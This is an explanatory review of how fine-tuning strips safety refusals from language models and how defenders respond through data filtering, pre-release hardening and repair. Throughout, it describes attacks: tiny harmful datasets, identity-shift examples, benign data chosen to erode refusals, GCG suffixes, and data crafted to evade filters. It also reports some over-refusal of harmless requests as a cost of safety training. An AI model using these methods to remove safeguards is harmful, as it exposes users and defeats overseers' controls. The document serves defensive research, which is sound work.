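# Keeping fine-tuned language models safe: filtering the data, hardening the model beforehand, or repairing it afterwards

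## Why does fine-tuning weaken safety, and where can a defender step in?

In pre-training, a large language model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, some of which covers fraud, weapons and malware. The developer then trains it to follow instructions and, through safety training, to refuse some of them. In the simplest form of safety training, developers pair unsafe prompts with refusals or harmless answers and train the model to reproduce those responses. Many add reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the answers that human raters prefer. According to *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026), safety training blocks over 95% of unsafe prompts on some benchmarks but also causes some false refusals, where the model declines a harmless request. Like any other output, a refusal is a string of words that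 training has made likely after a certain kind of request.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, more specific dataset. In supervised fine-tuning, each example consists of standing instructions $s_i$ (the "system prompt"), a user's message $u_i$ and the answer $a_i$ that the model should have given. Training looks for a change $\Delta\theta$ to the model's weights $\theta$ that makes those answers as probable as possible:

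$$\min_{\Delta\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p\,(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta+\Delta\theta)$$

Nothing in this sum mentions refusals. If the $m$ examples contain none, the optimiser has no reason to keep them.

Changing every weight takes a lot of computing resources, so many people use LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a pair of thin matrices beside each chosen weight matrix. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, a LoRA pair of rank 32 has about 262,000 numbers to train instead of about 16.8 million. Users may run the training themselves on an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and change, or use hosted fine-tuning, where they upload data and the provider trains and serves the model. Hosting prevents users from accessing the weights directly, but a policy brief from Stanford HAI (2024), the university's institute for human-centred AI, warned that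 it still brings the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones.

### The 2023 finding and a newer confirmation

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) ran the experiments behind that warning in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's hosted service and Llama-2-7b-Chat, a small open-weight model from Meta, on their own machines. They tested the models with 330 harmful instructions based on the two companies' lists of prohibited uses, and GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 5 for harm. Their "harmfulness rate" is the share of answers that scored 5.

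Fine-tuning on ten harmful requests with compliant answers, repeated five times, raised the rate of harmful responses from 1.8% to 88.8% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 50.0% in Llama-2. The GPT-3.5 job cost less than $0.20, and the Llama-2 attack took only five weight updates. The training examples did not overlap with the test requests, so the models had learned to comply with harmful requests in general.

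Fine-tuning can also weaken safety when there is no attacker. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned models for one pass over Alpaca, a public collection of about 50,000 everyday instructions with answers. The harmfulness rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. Fine-tuning on Dolly, a similar collection, did somewhat less damage. The term "harmful fine-tuning" therefore has to cover any fine-tuning that makes a safety-trained model comply with harmful requests, whether by intent or by accident.

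Newer models have the same weakness. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned all the weights of two of them on just 100 Alpaca examples. The share of harmful test prompts that drew an unsafe answer rose from 6.2% to 75.4% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 7.27% to 63.6% on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. These results don't show that models have become more fragile since 2023, because the training settings were harsher than in the Llama-2 run on Alpaca. Guo and colleagues made five passes in batches of 20, with a learning rate (the size of each update) of $5\times10^{-5}$, while the Llama-2 run used one pass, batches of 128 and a rate of $2\times10^{-5}$. Qi and colleagues had found that higher rates and smaller batches generally do more harm. The two teams also counted differently, since Guo and colleagues included every answer that their judge called unsafe.

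LoRA produced quite different results. After LoRA training on the same 100 examples, the unsafe share was 2.4% on Llama and 4.5% on Qwen, slightly below where each model started. With 5,000 examples, it reached 44.8% on Llama but only 9.09% on Qwen.

The type of benign data may also matter, though the evidence is mixed. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) report in their survey, *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, that training a Llama-2 model on SST2, a set of film-review snippets labelled positive or negative, barely changed its harmfulness. They had chosen a low learning rate partly to keep that change small. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) found more unsafe answers after training on SST2, and *RefusalGuard* (2026) found that LoRA training on school mathematics problems damaged safety substantially, though less than harmful data did. The danger of a benign dataset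 therefore depends on the training settings.

### Why refusals come loose

Researchers have proposed several explanations for why fine-tuning weakens safety, but none is settled. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) collects the main candidates. Safety training may shape little beyond the first few words of an answer, it may depend on a sparse set of weights, or it may leave the model in a "safe basin", a region of possible weights that further training can push it out of. *Unforgotten Safety* treats the loss of safety as catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose an old skill while learning a new one.

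Gradient conflict, a popular explanation for why fine-tuning weakens safety, evidently adds to the damage, but most of the damage remains without it. The idea is that a few unusual examples in the dataset pull the weights in directions that undo safety. Guo and colleagues tested this by training Llama on the 100 Alpaca examples that conflicted least with safety, according to one published ranking. The unsafe share of its responses still reached 52.7%, compared with 76.2% after training on 100 random examples.

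They argue that the model still recognises a harmful request after fine-tuning, and that the failure occurs in the last layers, where recognition has to turn into a refusal. When they decoded the model's internal state layer by layer, the signal for refusing still rose on harmful prompts, but the signal for complying had grown stronger.

Their other evidence is weaker than it looks. They measured how sensitive refusals are to small changes in the weights, using the largest eigenvalue of the empirical Fisher matrix

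$$\hat F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i g_i^{\top},$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient of the log-probability of a refusal to prompt $i$. In one module of the final layer this sensitivity rose 11.2-fold after fine-tuning, against 1.2-fold in a control on science questions. But such gradients tend to grow whenever the target answer becomes less likely, so a model that has stopped refusing will usually look more sensitive by this measure. Guo and colleagues also copied the final layer's state from the safe model into the damaged one, which restored 96.9% of the safe model's preference for refusing. A model reads its next word directly off that final state, so nearly any difference in behaviour would transfer in this way.

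Still, the account fits the finding that ten safety examples brought the unsafe share back to zero after fine-tuning on 100 examples. If the underlying recognition survives, repair should take little data.

Huang and colleagues distinguish two effects of training a model on harmful data. The model loses its refusals, so its error on the original safety examples rises. It also recovers harmful knowledge from pre-training, so its error on harmful answers it has never seen falls. Some defences try to protect the refusals, while others try to remove the harmful knowledge or make it hard to relearn.

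### One fine-tuning job from start to finish

Suppose an insurer wants a model that sorts letters from customers by type of claim, and buys hosted fine-tuning to get it.

A defender can act months before the fine-tuning job, when the provider gives the model its safety training. *Hardening* the model means changing that training before release so that later fine-tuning weakens the model's safety less. Papers also call this "immunization" or "alignment-stage defence". One common method simulates a harmful fine-tuning run during safety training and rewards the model for resisting it. Adding more refusal examples is not enough. Guo and colleagues gave Llama about 10,000 extra refusal examples, which reduced its share of unsafe responses to 0%, but fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples then raised it to 59.6%.

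Next the insurer uploads its letters. OpenAI's customer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, lists a minimum of ten examples, the same number Qi and colleagues needed. The provider can then apply *data filtering*, removing examples it judges likely to damage safety. The harmful fraction, written $p$ by Huang and colleagues, is the share of harmful examples in the upload. It may be above zero because the insurer is malicious or because nobody checked the letters. At $p=0$, the job is an ordinary benign one.

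A defender can next step in during the training run. A *training-time defence* changes how the model is trained, for instance by penalising it for drifting far from its original behaviour, freezing certain layers, or mixing in safety examples. Qi and colleagues tested the last of these on GPT-3.5 Turbo. With 100 harmful examples in the data, adding 100 safety examples cut the harmfulness rate from 91.8% to 23.0%, still far above the 1.8% measured before fine-tuning.

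After fine-tuning ends, the provider can attempt *repair* (also called "post-fine-tuning defence" or "realignment"), which restores safety in a model that fine-tuning has damaged. Some repairs briefly retrain the model on refusals, while others edit the weights directly, for example by removing the part of the change that seems to cause harm. Providers do not normally repeat the full safety training after each job because, according to Huang and colleagues, it costs too much and may erase the fine-tuning the customer paid for.

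A provider can also test the finished model and decline to release it. OpenAI tests each fine-tuned model in 13 categories, such as hate and illicit advice, and blocks deployment if too many answers in a category fail. This testing doesn't repair the model. OpenAI is also winding down its self-serve fine-tuning platform, which, according to its *Deprecations* page, closed to new customers on May 7, 2026. Existing customers can't start new jobs from January 6, 2027.

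| Point in the job | Defence | What the defender needs |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training | Hardening | The model before release, and often a stock of harmful examples to train against |
| Upload | Data filtering | The user's data |
| Training run | Training-time defence | Control of the training procedure, and often a stock of safety examples |
| After the run | Repair | The finished weights, and often safety examples or an undamaged copy of the model |

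Huang and colleagues organised their survey around three stages: alignment, fine-tuning and post-fine-tuning. The current version adds a fourth, pre-training, for work that cleans the original text corpus. They put data filtering in the fine-tuning stage with training-time defences, which is reasonable by timing, but the two require different access. A filter needs to see the customer's letters but can leave the training code alone, while a drift penalty needs the training code but can work without anyone reading the letters. *SafeTuneBed* (Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla, 2025), a toolkit for comparing defences, uses nearly the same three stages but calls them "immunization", "in-training safeguards" and "post-tuning repair".

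All of this assumes that a provider controls the fine-tuning job. When users fine-tune an open-weight model themselves, only hardening is sure to be in place, as Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) point out in *TamperBench*.

### Two numbers for every defence

Researchers judge a defence by how harmful the model is after fine-tuning and how well it does the user's task, which Huang and colleagues call the harmful score and the fine-tune accuracy. A defence has *resistance* if the harmful score is low and *stability* if the accuracy is close to that of undefended training.

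Some invented figures for the insurer show why one number is not enough. The test uses 100 harmful prompts and a batch of letters the model has not seen.

| Model | Harmful answers out of 100 | Letters sorted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 2 | 55% |
| Fine-tuned, no defence | 60 | 90% |
| Fine-tuned with defence A | 3 | 57% |
| Fine-tuned with defence B | 15 | 88% |

Defence A reduces harm far more than defence B, but it does so by preventing the model from learning much of anything. The provider could have had a slightly better result by discarding the letters and returning the original model. Defence B keeps nearly all of the benefit of fine-tuning and removes three-quarters of the harm, though 15 harmful answers in 100 may still be too many. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake of measuring only performance on the task. In Huang and colleagues' experiments,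 accuracy on the user's task hardly changed as the harmful fraction of the data rose, so an insurer who checked only how well the model sorted letters would not notice that it had stopped refusing harmful requests.

Harm figures need careful reading because papers use the same name for different measures. A *harmfulness score* may be a percentage of unsafe answers or an average rating from 1 to 5. *Attack success rate* usually means the percentage of harmful test requests that the model does not refuse, even when there is no attack. In *SafeTuneBed*, any answer without a refusal keyword counts as a successful attack, including gibberish. Guo and colleagues instead ask a second language model whether each answer is unsafe. The choice of method can change the result. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) rejects keyword matching, arguing that it misses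 refusals in fine-tuned models and that how many it misses depends on the model's style.

A measure of general ability is also useful, because a high unsafe share can make a model look dangerous when it has lost much of its ability. When Guo and colleagues trained all of Llama's weights on 5,000 Alpaca examples, the unsafe share was 71.2%, but the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, had dropped from 68.64% to 27.97%. Guessing gets 25%, since each question has four options.

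## What can filtering the training data stop, and what does it let through?

A filter can check whether each uploaded example has harmful content, or estimate how far training on it would push the model away from safe behaviour. The two methods often give different results, because training on text with harmless content can still make a model less safe.

### Content filters

A content filter is usually a language model trained to recognise harmful text, such as Meta's Llama Guard or the model behind OpenAI's Moderation API. For each training example, the provider gives the filter the request and its answer, gets back a label or a probability of harm, and drops the example if it fails. According to Huang and colleagues, OpenAI and Google both adopted such filters after the first fine-tuning attacks appeared.

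Moderators make mistakes in both directions. Huang and colleagues measured the moderation model that accompanies BeaverTails, a safety dataset, and found that it passed 7.71% of harmful examples and wrongly flagged 3.64% of harmless ones. With those rates, an upload with harmful fraction $p$ has this harmful fraction after filtering:

$$p' = \frac{0.0771\,p}{0.0771\,p + 0.9636\,(1-p)}$$

Suppose the insurer uploads 1,000 examples and 100 of them are harmful. About 8 harmful examples get through ($100 \times 0.0771$), and the filter removes about 33 of the 900 harmless ones ($900 \times 0.0364$). That leaves 875 examples, of which about 0.9% are harmful, down from 10%.

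The filter does worse on other uploads. If only 10 of the 1,000 examples are harmful, it removes 9 of them along with 36 harmless ones, so four-fifths of what it removes is harmless. If 900 are harmful, 69 of them get through along with 96 harmless ones, leaving a filtered set that is still 42% harmful. However, a provider who saw the filter reject 83% of an upload would presumably refuse the job.

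Eight harmful examples may be enough to do damage. Ten were enough for Qi and colleagues, but they used no harmless data to dilute them. Dilution may help less than one would expect from the percentages. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 finding by Souly and colleagues that the number of planted examples needed to compromise a model stays nearly constant as the dataset grows. Huang and colleagues found that harm rises with the harmful fraction, but they kept the dataset at 1,000 examples, so the number of harmful examples rose too.

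In *GradShield*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) come closest to a direct test of filtering. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 dialogues with summaries, plus 100 harmful requests with compliant answers, then asked it 100 harmful questions. The attack success rate, meaning the share of answers that contained no refusal phrase, was 4% before fine-tuning and 98% after training on all the data. It was 7% when Llama Guard filtered the data first and 75% when OpenAI's moderator did.

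The harmless data mixed in with the harmful examples that a filter misses also seems to matter. Hu and colleagues repeated the experiment with other tasks in place of the dialogues, again filtering with OpenAI's moderator. Attack success was 52% with school mathematics, 87% with news classification and 98% with easy science questions. The harmful examples came from the same collection each time and the moderator judges each example separately, so it probably missed a similar number in each case. It would therefore be hard to set a number of missed examples that is safe for every task.

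### Scoring what an example does to the model

GradShield, the filter that Hu and colleagues propose, scores each example by its likely effect on the model's safety. The ideal score for an example $x$ would come from fine-tuning the model with and without it:

$$\text{FIHS}^*(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\text{Safety}(\theta^*_{\setminus x})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\text{Safety}(\theta^*)\big]$$

FIHS stands for "Finetuning Implicit Harmfulness Score", $\theta^*$ is the model trained on everything, and $\theta^*_{\setminus x}$ is the model trained on everything except $x$. A positive score means that the model would have been safer without the example. Nobody can afford to compute this, since it takes at least one extra training run per example, so GradShield uses an approximation:

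$$\text{FIHS}(x) = g\big(\nabla_\theta L(\theta_0, x)\big)\cdot \nabla_\theta S(\theta_0, x_s)$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the model before fine-tuning, $L$ is the training loss on the example $x$, $g$ is the optimiser's adjustment to a gradient, and $S$ measures how safely the model responds to one harmful test prompt, $x_s$. The gradient of $L$ points in the direction that increases the loss, and training moves the weights the opposite way. The gradient of $S$ points in the direction that makes the model safer. If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on $x$ will make the model less safe.

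In a model with only two weights and a safety gradient of $(3,-1)$, an example whose loss gradient is $(2,0)$ scores $3\times2 + (-1)\times0 = 6$, so training on it reduces safety. An example whose loss gradient is $(-1,1)$ scores $-4$, so training on it makes the model slightly safer.

The formula needs a safety measure that has a gradient, which a count of refusals does not. Hu and colleagues use the model's raw score for "I" as the first word of its answer, minus its raw score for "Sure", because refusals tend to start "I cannot" and compliant answers often start "Sure". Several checks supported this simple measure. During harmful fine-tuning, Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5 switched from "I" to "Sure" within 10 to 15 updates, at about the time that attack success rose. Scores from a single test prompt correlated at 0.92 with the average from nine others. When they gave every harmful training answer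 a different opening, attack success after filtering was still only 7%.

The provider still has to choose a cut-off without knowing how much of an upload is harmful. GradShield first fine-tunes the model on the whole upload and tests it. If the model passes, the provider releases it without scoring any examples. If it fails, GradShield scores every example and fits the scores with a single bell curve and with a mixture of two. If the mixture fits much better, GradShield removes every example that scores above the highest score in the lower of the mixture's two groups. Otherwise, it removes every example that scores more than two standard deviations above the mean, which is about 2% of the data on a perfect bell curve. The provider then trains a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining data and tests again, lowering the cut-off if the model is still unsafe and raising it if the model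 does the task badly. After a set number of failed rounds, the provider rejects the job.

The table gives attack success rates for Llama-3.1 after one round of filtering. The "red-team" examples come from conversations in which people tried to get harmful answers from a model. The "identity-shift" examples are meant to change the role the model takes on and contain nothing openly harmful.

| 100 examples added to 1,000 dialogues | No defence | OpenAI Moderation | Llama Guard | GradShield |
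|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful answers | 98% | 75% | 7% | 1% |
| Red-team conversations | 16% | 21% | 11% | 6% |
| Identity-shift examples | 75% | 29% | 53% | 1% |

GradShield's advantage is clearest on the identity-shift data. The figures there are averages over five runs, and the Llama Guard result varied widely, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. Oddly, filtering with OpenAI's moderator cut attack success by more than half, even though Hu and colleagues report that it could not distinguish identity-shift examples from benign ones.

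The model scored 0.53 on summarising with or without the GradShield filter, up from 0.34 before fine-tuning. Datasets with more harmful examples needed more filtering. When half of a 1,000-example dataset was harmful, one round of filtering left attack success at 26% and a second reduced it to 1%. When 90% was harmful, attack success was still 25% after two rounds.

Scoring takes about as long as one pass through the data, which Hu and colleagues describe as a 25% overhead on a job of four passes, but that figure leaves out the retraining. A job that fails its first test needs four passes, then the scoring, then up to four more passes, so it can take more than twice as long as an ordinary job. Honest customers would rarely need this extra work if their models usually pass the first test.

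GradShield also needs a safe starting model and a trustworthy safety test. When Hu and colleagues computed scores with a model already trained on harmful data, the filter no longer separated good examples from bad. Attackers can design harmful data to pass filters, and several attacks in Huang and colleagues' survey do this.

### The case for filtering

Filtering removes the cause of the damage before training, so no later step has to counteract it. The provider can keep the same model and training method. Rejected examples are also much easier to inspect than a change to the weights, and the provider can send them back to the customer with an explanation.

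Filtering had a large advantage over other defences on the openly harmful data in the GradShield experiments. Adding 100 safety examples to the training data, a training-time defence, left attack success at 93%. Safe LoRA, a repair method that adjusts the weights after fine-tuning, left it at 99%. On the red-team conversations, however, adding safety examples brought attack success down to 0%, compared with 6% for GradShield. Hu and colleagues did not test any hardening method.

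A filtered dataset can also serve more than one model. Reddy and colleagues used a small model with 0.6 billion parameters to score 939,343 examples from Tulu 3, a public instruction dataset. They compared each example's gradient with the gradients of known unsafe answers, using only the model's last four blocks of layers to save time. Scoring took about an hour on eight high-end graphics processors. Removing the highest-scoring 20% of examples made three larger models from different families harder to attack.

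### Damage from data that looks harmless

The main weakness of filtering is that it judges examples one by one, and harm is not always visible in a single example, as the damage from Alpaca and Dolly showed. Some ordinary examples do more damage than others. As Reddy and colleagues recount, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) picked 100 benign examples whose gradients resembled those of harmful data. Training on them raised attack success to over 70%, against 13% for a random 100. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, look for such examples without computing gradients. Their method, LARF, has two stages:

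1. They strengthen or weaken each layer of the model by 10% or 20% and count how often it then refuses borderline but harmless requests. The layer with the largest effect is the "safety-sensitive" one, which was the 13th in Llama-3.1 and the 18th in Qwen2.5.
2. They record that layer's internal state for harmful requests paired with harmful answers, and for the same requests paired with refusals, and average each group. A training example's score is its similarity to the harmful average minus its similarity to the refusal average.

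To check the ranking, Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1 on different sets of 1,000 Alpaca examples. Attack success on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, was 3.5% before training and 18.5% after training on random examples. Training on the 1,000 highest-scoring examples raised it to 39%, while training on the 1,000 lowest-scoring ones lowered it to 0%. Of the high-scoring examples, 872 had answers written point by point, compared with 276 in a typical thousand. Li and colleagues suggest that long, organised answers are the opposite of a short refusal, so training on them makes the model less likely to refuse.

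*DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measures something similar more directly. It finds the direction in the model's internal state that separates complying with a harmful request from refusing it, then scores each training answer by how much further it lies in the complying direction than the model's own answer does. The riskiest Dolly examples included a sentimental reflection on parenting and a joking list of ways to lose all your money. The safest included a question about whether cats have wings. Brainstorming and open-ended questions were common among the risky examples, while classification and extracting facts from a passage were common among the safe ones. The insurer only needs its letters sorted, which is a classification task, so its training data is probably among the safer kinds.

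Zhang and colleagues also ranked the same data with Llama Guard. After training on the 1,000 Dolly examples that Llama Guard rated most harmful, Llama-3 had an attack success rate of 82.5% on DirectHarm4, another set of harmful requests. The rate was lower after training on the 1,000 that Llama Guard rated least harmful, but it was still 66.75%, compared with 2% for the 1,000 that DataShield rated safest. A low harm rating from a content filter is therefore weak evidence that an ordinary example is safe to train on.

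### How much the model-based scores recover

Defenders of filtering can reply that scores like these catch what moderators miss. That is true, but the most impressive results come from training on a hand-picked thousand examples, and a customer wants to use nearly the whole upload. Zhang and colleagues ran a more realistic test in which they took 10,000 examples, removed the riskiest 20% and trained on the rest. These are the attack success rates on DirectHarm4:

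| Model and data | Before fine-tuning | Unfiltered data | Riskiest 20% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, Alpaca | 12.75% | 23.75% | 14.25% |
| Llama-3, Dolly | 12.75% | 79.00% | 60.00% |
| Llama-3.1, Alpaca | 11.00% | 61.75% | 32.50% |
| Llama-3.1, Dolly | 11.00% | 80.50% | 47.00% |
| Qwen2.5, Alpaca | 9.50% | 61.75% | 26.75% |
| Qwen2.5, Dolly | 9.50% | 78.50% | 51.25% |

Filtering helped in every row, but the result came close to the original model only in the first, where fine-tuning had done little damage. On Dolly, filtering reversed between 29% and 48% of the rise. There was no comparison run with a random fifth of the data removed, so some of that improvement may come simply from training on less data. LARF did slightly worse than DataShield in all six rows.

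Li and colleagues compared LARF with random removal on more specialised data and found smaller gains. They removed 2,000 of 10,000 examples by each method and measured the share of answers that GPT-4o gave the worst harm rating. For Llama-3.1, the share was 14.5% after random removal and 10.25% after LARF on programming data, and 11% and 10.25% on medical questions. LARF made no difference on mathematics. They accept that "data-only filtering cannot fully prevent safety degradation" and suggest combining it with safer training methods.

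The Tulu 3 experiment fits the same pattern. Reddy and colleagues attacked their trained models with GCG, an automated search for text that, when added to a harmful request, makes a model comply. For Qwen, attack success was 47.7% with no filtering, 47.3% after a language model had removed the 20% of examples it judged least safe, and 37% after gradient filtering. For Llama, the figures were 38%, 39% and 30%. Filtering with the language model had no measurable effect, while gradient filtering cut the attack success rate by about a fifth. These percentages are not comparable with those in the table, because the models are small, with one to two billion parameters, and GCG is a much stronger test than a plain harmful question.

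Insecure code is harder to filter out. Fine-tuning on code with hidden security flaws can make a model give malicious advice on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. Reddy and colleagues scored 6,000 insecure examples and 6,000 closely matched secure ones by comparing their gradients with those of the harmful answers that such models later gave. A random insecure example scored higher than a random secure one 86.5% of the time for a Mistral model but only 60.4% of the time for Qwen, where guessing would give 50%. The scores also came from models that were already misaligned, so a provider would have to train the bad model first. This makes the method more useful for tracing the cause afterwards than for screening an upload.

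Researchers don't agree on which harmless-looking examples are dangerous. LARF and DataShield both point to long answers. Reddy and colleagues' filter tended to remove direct tasks, such as simple coding requests and arithmetic word problems, though they stress that these patterns are only suggestive. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* warns that raw gradient scores are biased towards examples with short answers, which aren't always more harmful, and corrects for this by rescaling each example's update.

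The damage may not come from any small group of examples. In the gradient-conflict test by Guo and colleagues, even the top-ranked examples did about as much damage as random ones. This is hard to reconcile with the very safe sets of low-scoring examples found with LARF and DataShield, though those methods ranked examples differently.

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* offers a reason why removing the worst examples helps only partly. As Qwen3-8B was fine-tuned on 5,000 Dolly examples, its weights drifted steadily in the direction that training on harmful data would move them. A safety rating fell only from about 5 to 4 during most of this drift, then collapsed to below 1 even though the drift had slowed. If damage builds up this way, filtering out the examples that move the weights furthest in that direction delays the collapse, but enough weaker examples can still cause it.

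*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) makes the more basic objection that gradient filters use gradients only from the start of training. Early updates may avoid the weights that matter for safety, but the curvature of the training loss later steers training towards them. Under the paper's theoretical model, the loss of safety grows with the fourth power of training time, so doubling the training time makes it sixteen times as large.

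GradShield's mathematics allows for this, because its theorem averages the score over all the weights the model passes through during training, whereas the practical version uses only the starting weights. The error term also grows, relative to the score, with the number of updates multiplied by the learning rate. This matters less for openly harmful examples, which weaken safety from the first update. For ordinary data, GradShield's safety test of the trained model is probably a better guide than any score computed beforehand, because it measures the combined effect of all the examples.

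## How can a model be hardened before anyone fine-tunes it?

Hardening has to prepare a model for data that nobody has seen yet, unlike filtering, which inspects data after it is uploaded. Four methods from 2024 attempt this. Vaccine, Booster and TAR simulate part of a later attack during safety training, while RepNoise is meant to remove the harmful information that the attack would recover.

### What a hardened model has to do

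*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) proposes four conditions for judging hardening methods. It assumes an attacker who has the resources for some fine-tuning but not for training a model from scratch. Let $M_0$ be the original model and $M^*_t$ the hardened model after $t$ steps of training on the attacker's data $D_{\text{harmful}}$. Let $f$ measure harmfulness, $g$ measure ability, and $\phi$ be the most harm the defender will accept.

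- *Resistance* has a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, $f(M^*_t, D_{\text{harmful}}) \le \phi$ for every $t$, however long the attacker trains. In the weak form, the model does eventually cross the threshold, but only after more steps than the attacker can afford.
- *Stability* means that hardening leaves the model about as good at harmless tasks as it was before: $g(M^*_0, D_{\text{ref}}) \approx g(M_0, D_{\text{ref}})$, where $D_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference set of such tasks.
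- *Generalisation* means that the model resists attacks with examples the defender never had. These may be new examples of the same kind of harm (in-domain) or a different kind altogether (cross-domain).
- *Trainability* means that a customer can fine-tune the hardened model on harmless data and reach about the same performance as with the original, in about the same number of steps.

Trainability is optional, because a model that nobody can fine-tune is still safe from harmful fine-tuning. But Rosati and colleagues expect that ordinary users would have a reason to undo the defence if it stopped them from fine-tuning the model. Here, trainability includes accuracy on the customer's own task, which some papers count as stability.

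They recommend that the defender set the harmfulness threshold $\phi$ to the original model's level before any attack. A looser standard requires only that the hardened model be less harmful than an undefended one after the same attack, but they would not call meeting it a defence. Most of the original results for the four methods meet only the looser standard.

### Protecting the refusals

A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, called embeddings or representations, and each layer turns the lists it receives into new ones. In *Vaccine*, Huang, Hu and Liu (2024) measured how far the embeddings of safety examples moved during fine-tuning, and found that they moved further when the upload contained more harmful data. If fine-tuning changes a layer's weight matrix from $W$ to $W+\Delta W$, the layer's output for an input $x$ changes from $Wx$ to $Wx+\Delta W x$. The researchers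 call the extra $\Delta W x$ "harmful embedding drift". The later layers learned to produce refusals from embeddings without this drift.

Vaccine adds an artificial drift during safety training, so that the model learns to refuse in spite of it:

$$\min_{w}\ \max_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}\big(\tilde f_{w,\epsilon}(x_i),\,y_i\big), \qquad e_l = f_{w_l}(e_{l-1})+\epsilon_l$$

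Here $w$ is the model's weights, $x_i$ is one of $N$ harmful requests, $y_i$ is its safe answer, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss, which is high when the model gives $y_i$ a low probability. Layer $l$ takes the embedding $e_{l-1}$ from the layer below, applies its usual function $f_{w_l}$ and adds a shift $\epsilon_l$. Together, the shifts form $\epsilon$, whose length cannot exceed $\rho$, and $\tilde f_{w,\epsilon}$ is the whole model with these shifts. The inner maximisation finds the shift that most damages the refusals, and the outer minimisation finds weights with which the model still refuses under that shift.

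Finding the worst shift exactly would be slow, so Vaccine treats the loss as a straight line near the current embeddings. The worst shift then points along the gradient:

$$\epsilon_l = \rho\,\frac{\nabla_{e_l}\mathcal{L}}{\|\nabla\mathcal{L}(e_1,\dots,e_L)\|}$$

The denominator is the combined length of the gradient over all $L$ layers. In a model with two layers and one number in each embedding, gradients of 3 and 4 have a combined length of 5, so $\rho=2$ gives shifts of 1.2 and 1.6. Each training step therefore takes two passes. The first computes the gradients and uses them to calculate the shifts. The second runs the same examples with the shifts added and updates the weights.

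The direction of the shift matters. Random noise strong enough to noticeably lower the harmful score also ruined the model's accuracy on the user's task, whereas the gradient-based shift lowered the score with little loss of accuracy.

The second pass roughly doubles the time for safety training. *Targeted Vaccine* (2024), a follow-up that shifts only selected layers, also criticises the original's memory use, because the processor has to store gradients and shifts for every layer. But Huang and colleagues measured an increase of only about 0.1 GB on Llama-2-7B.

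Vaccine's original results, from February 2024, were modest. After fine-tuning on 900 film-review snippets and 100 harmful examples, a Llama-2-7B model with ordinary safety training gave unsafe answers to 55.2% of test prompts, compared with 48.2% for a model trained with Vaccine. The Vaccine model was slightly less accurate on the reviews, at 93.8% compared with 94.4%. It had already given unsafe answers to 43.8% of the prompts before fine-tuning, so the experiment is only weak evidence of how well the method would protect a model that reliably refuses harmful requests.

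### Removing the harmful content

Vaccine leaves whatever the model knows about fraud or weapons in place. RepNoise, which Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, introduced in May 2024, goes after that knowledge. Their starting point was evidence that ordinary safety training only routes around harmful representations, which makes them easy to recover. The method trains the model on a loss with three parts:

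$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RepNoise}} = \ell_{\text{stability}} + \alpha\,\ell_{\text{noise}} - \beta\,\ell_{\text{ascent}}$$

The first part, $\ell_{\text{stability}}$, is the ordinary loss on harmless examples, which preserves the model's general ability. The last part, $\ell_{\text{ascent}}$, is the loss on harmful answers. Because it has a minus sign, training raises it, so harmful answers become less likely. The middle part compares the model's representations of harmful text with random noise:

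$$\ell_{\text{noise}} = \mathrm{KL}\big(p(Z\mid X)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big)$$

$X$ is a harmful text, $Z$ is its representation inside the model, and $\mathcal{N}(0,I)$ is a standard bell curve in every dimension. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they match. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much the second and third parts count. If the representation of every harmful text had the same distribution, $Z$ would carry no information about $X$, and no later layer could recover it.

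In practice, Rosati and colleagues replace the KL divergence with a statistic that compares a sample of harmful representations with a sample of noise at every layer. This weakens the argument, since a batch of representations can look like noise as a whole even if each text can still be identified from its own representation. They also pair each harmful answer with a refusal to the same question and don't apply the noising to words the two share, so that the model can still read the question.

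The main test used Llama-2-7b-Chat and a classifier that scored answers from 0 (harmless) to 1. Training on 10,000 harmful examples raised the undefended model's average score from 0.05 to 0.74. With RepNoise, the score reached only 0.12. Without RepNoise's noise term, it reached 0.70, so nearly all of the protection depends on that term. The protection also disappeared when the researchers froze the first ten or so layers during hardening, which shows that changes to the early layers are important too.

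General ability barely changed. The score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, went from 46% to 45%, and the hardened model learned five harmless writing tasks as well as the original did. But on questions that only sound dangerous, such as what a bomb is, the share of fully helpful answers fell from 88% to 71%, a decline that didn't show up on standard exams.

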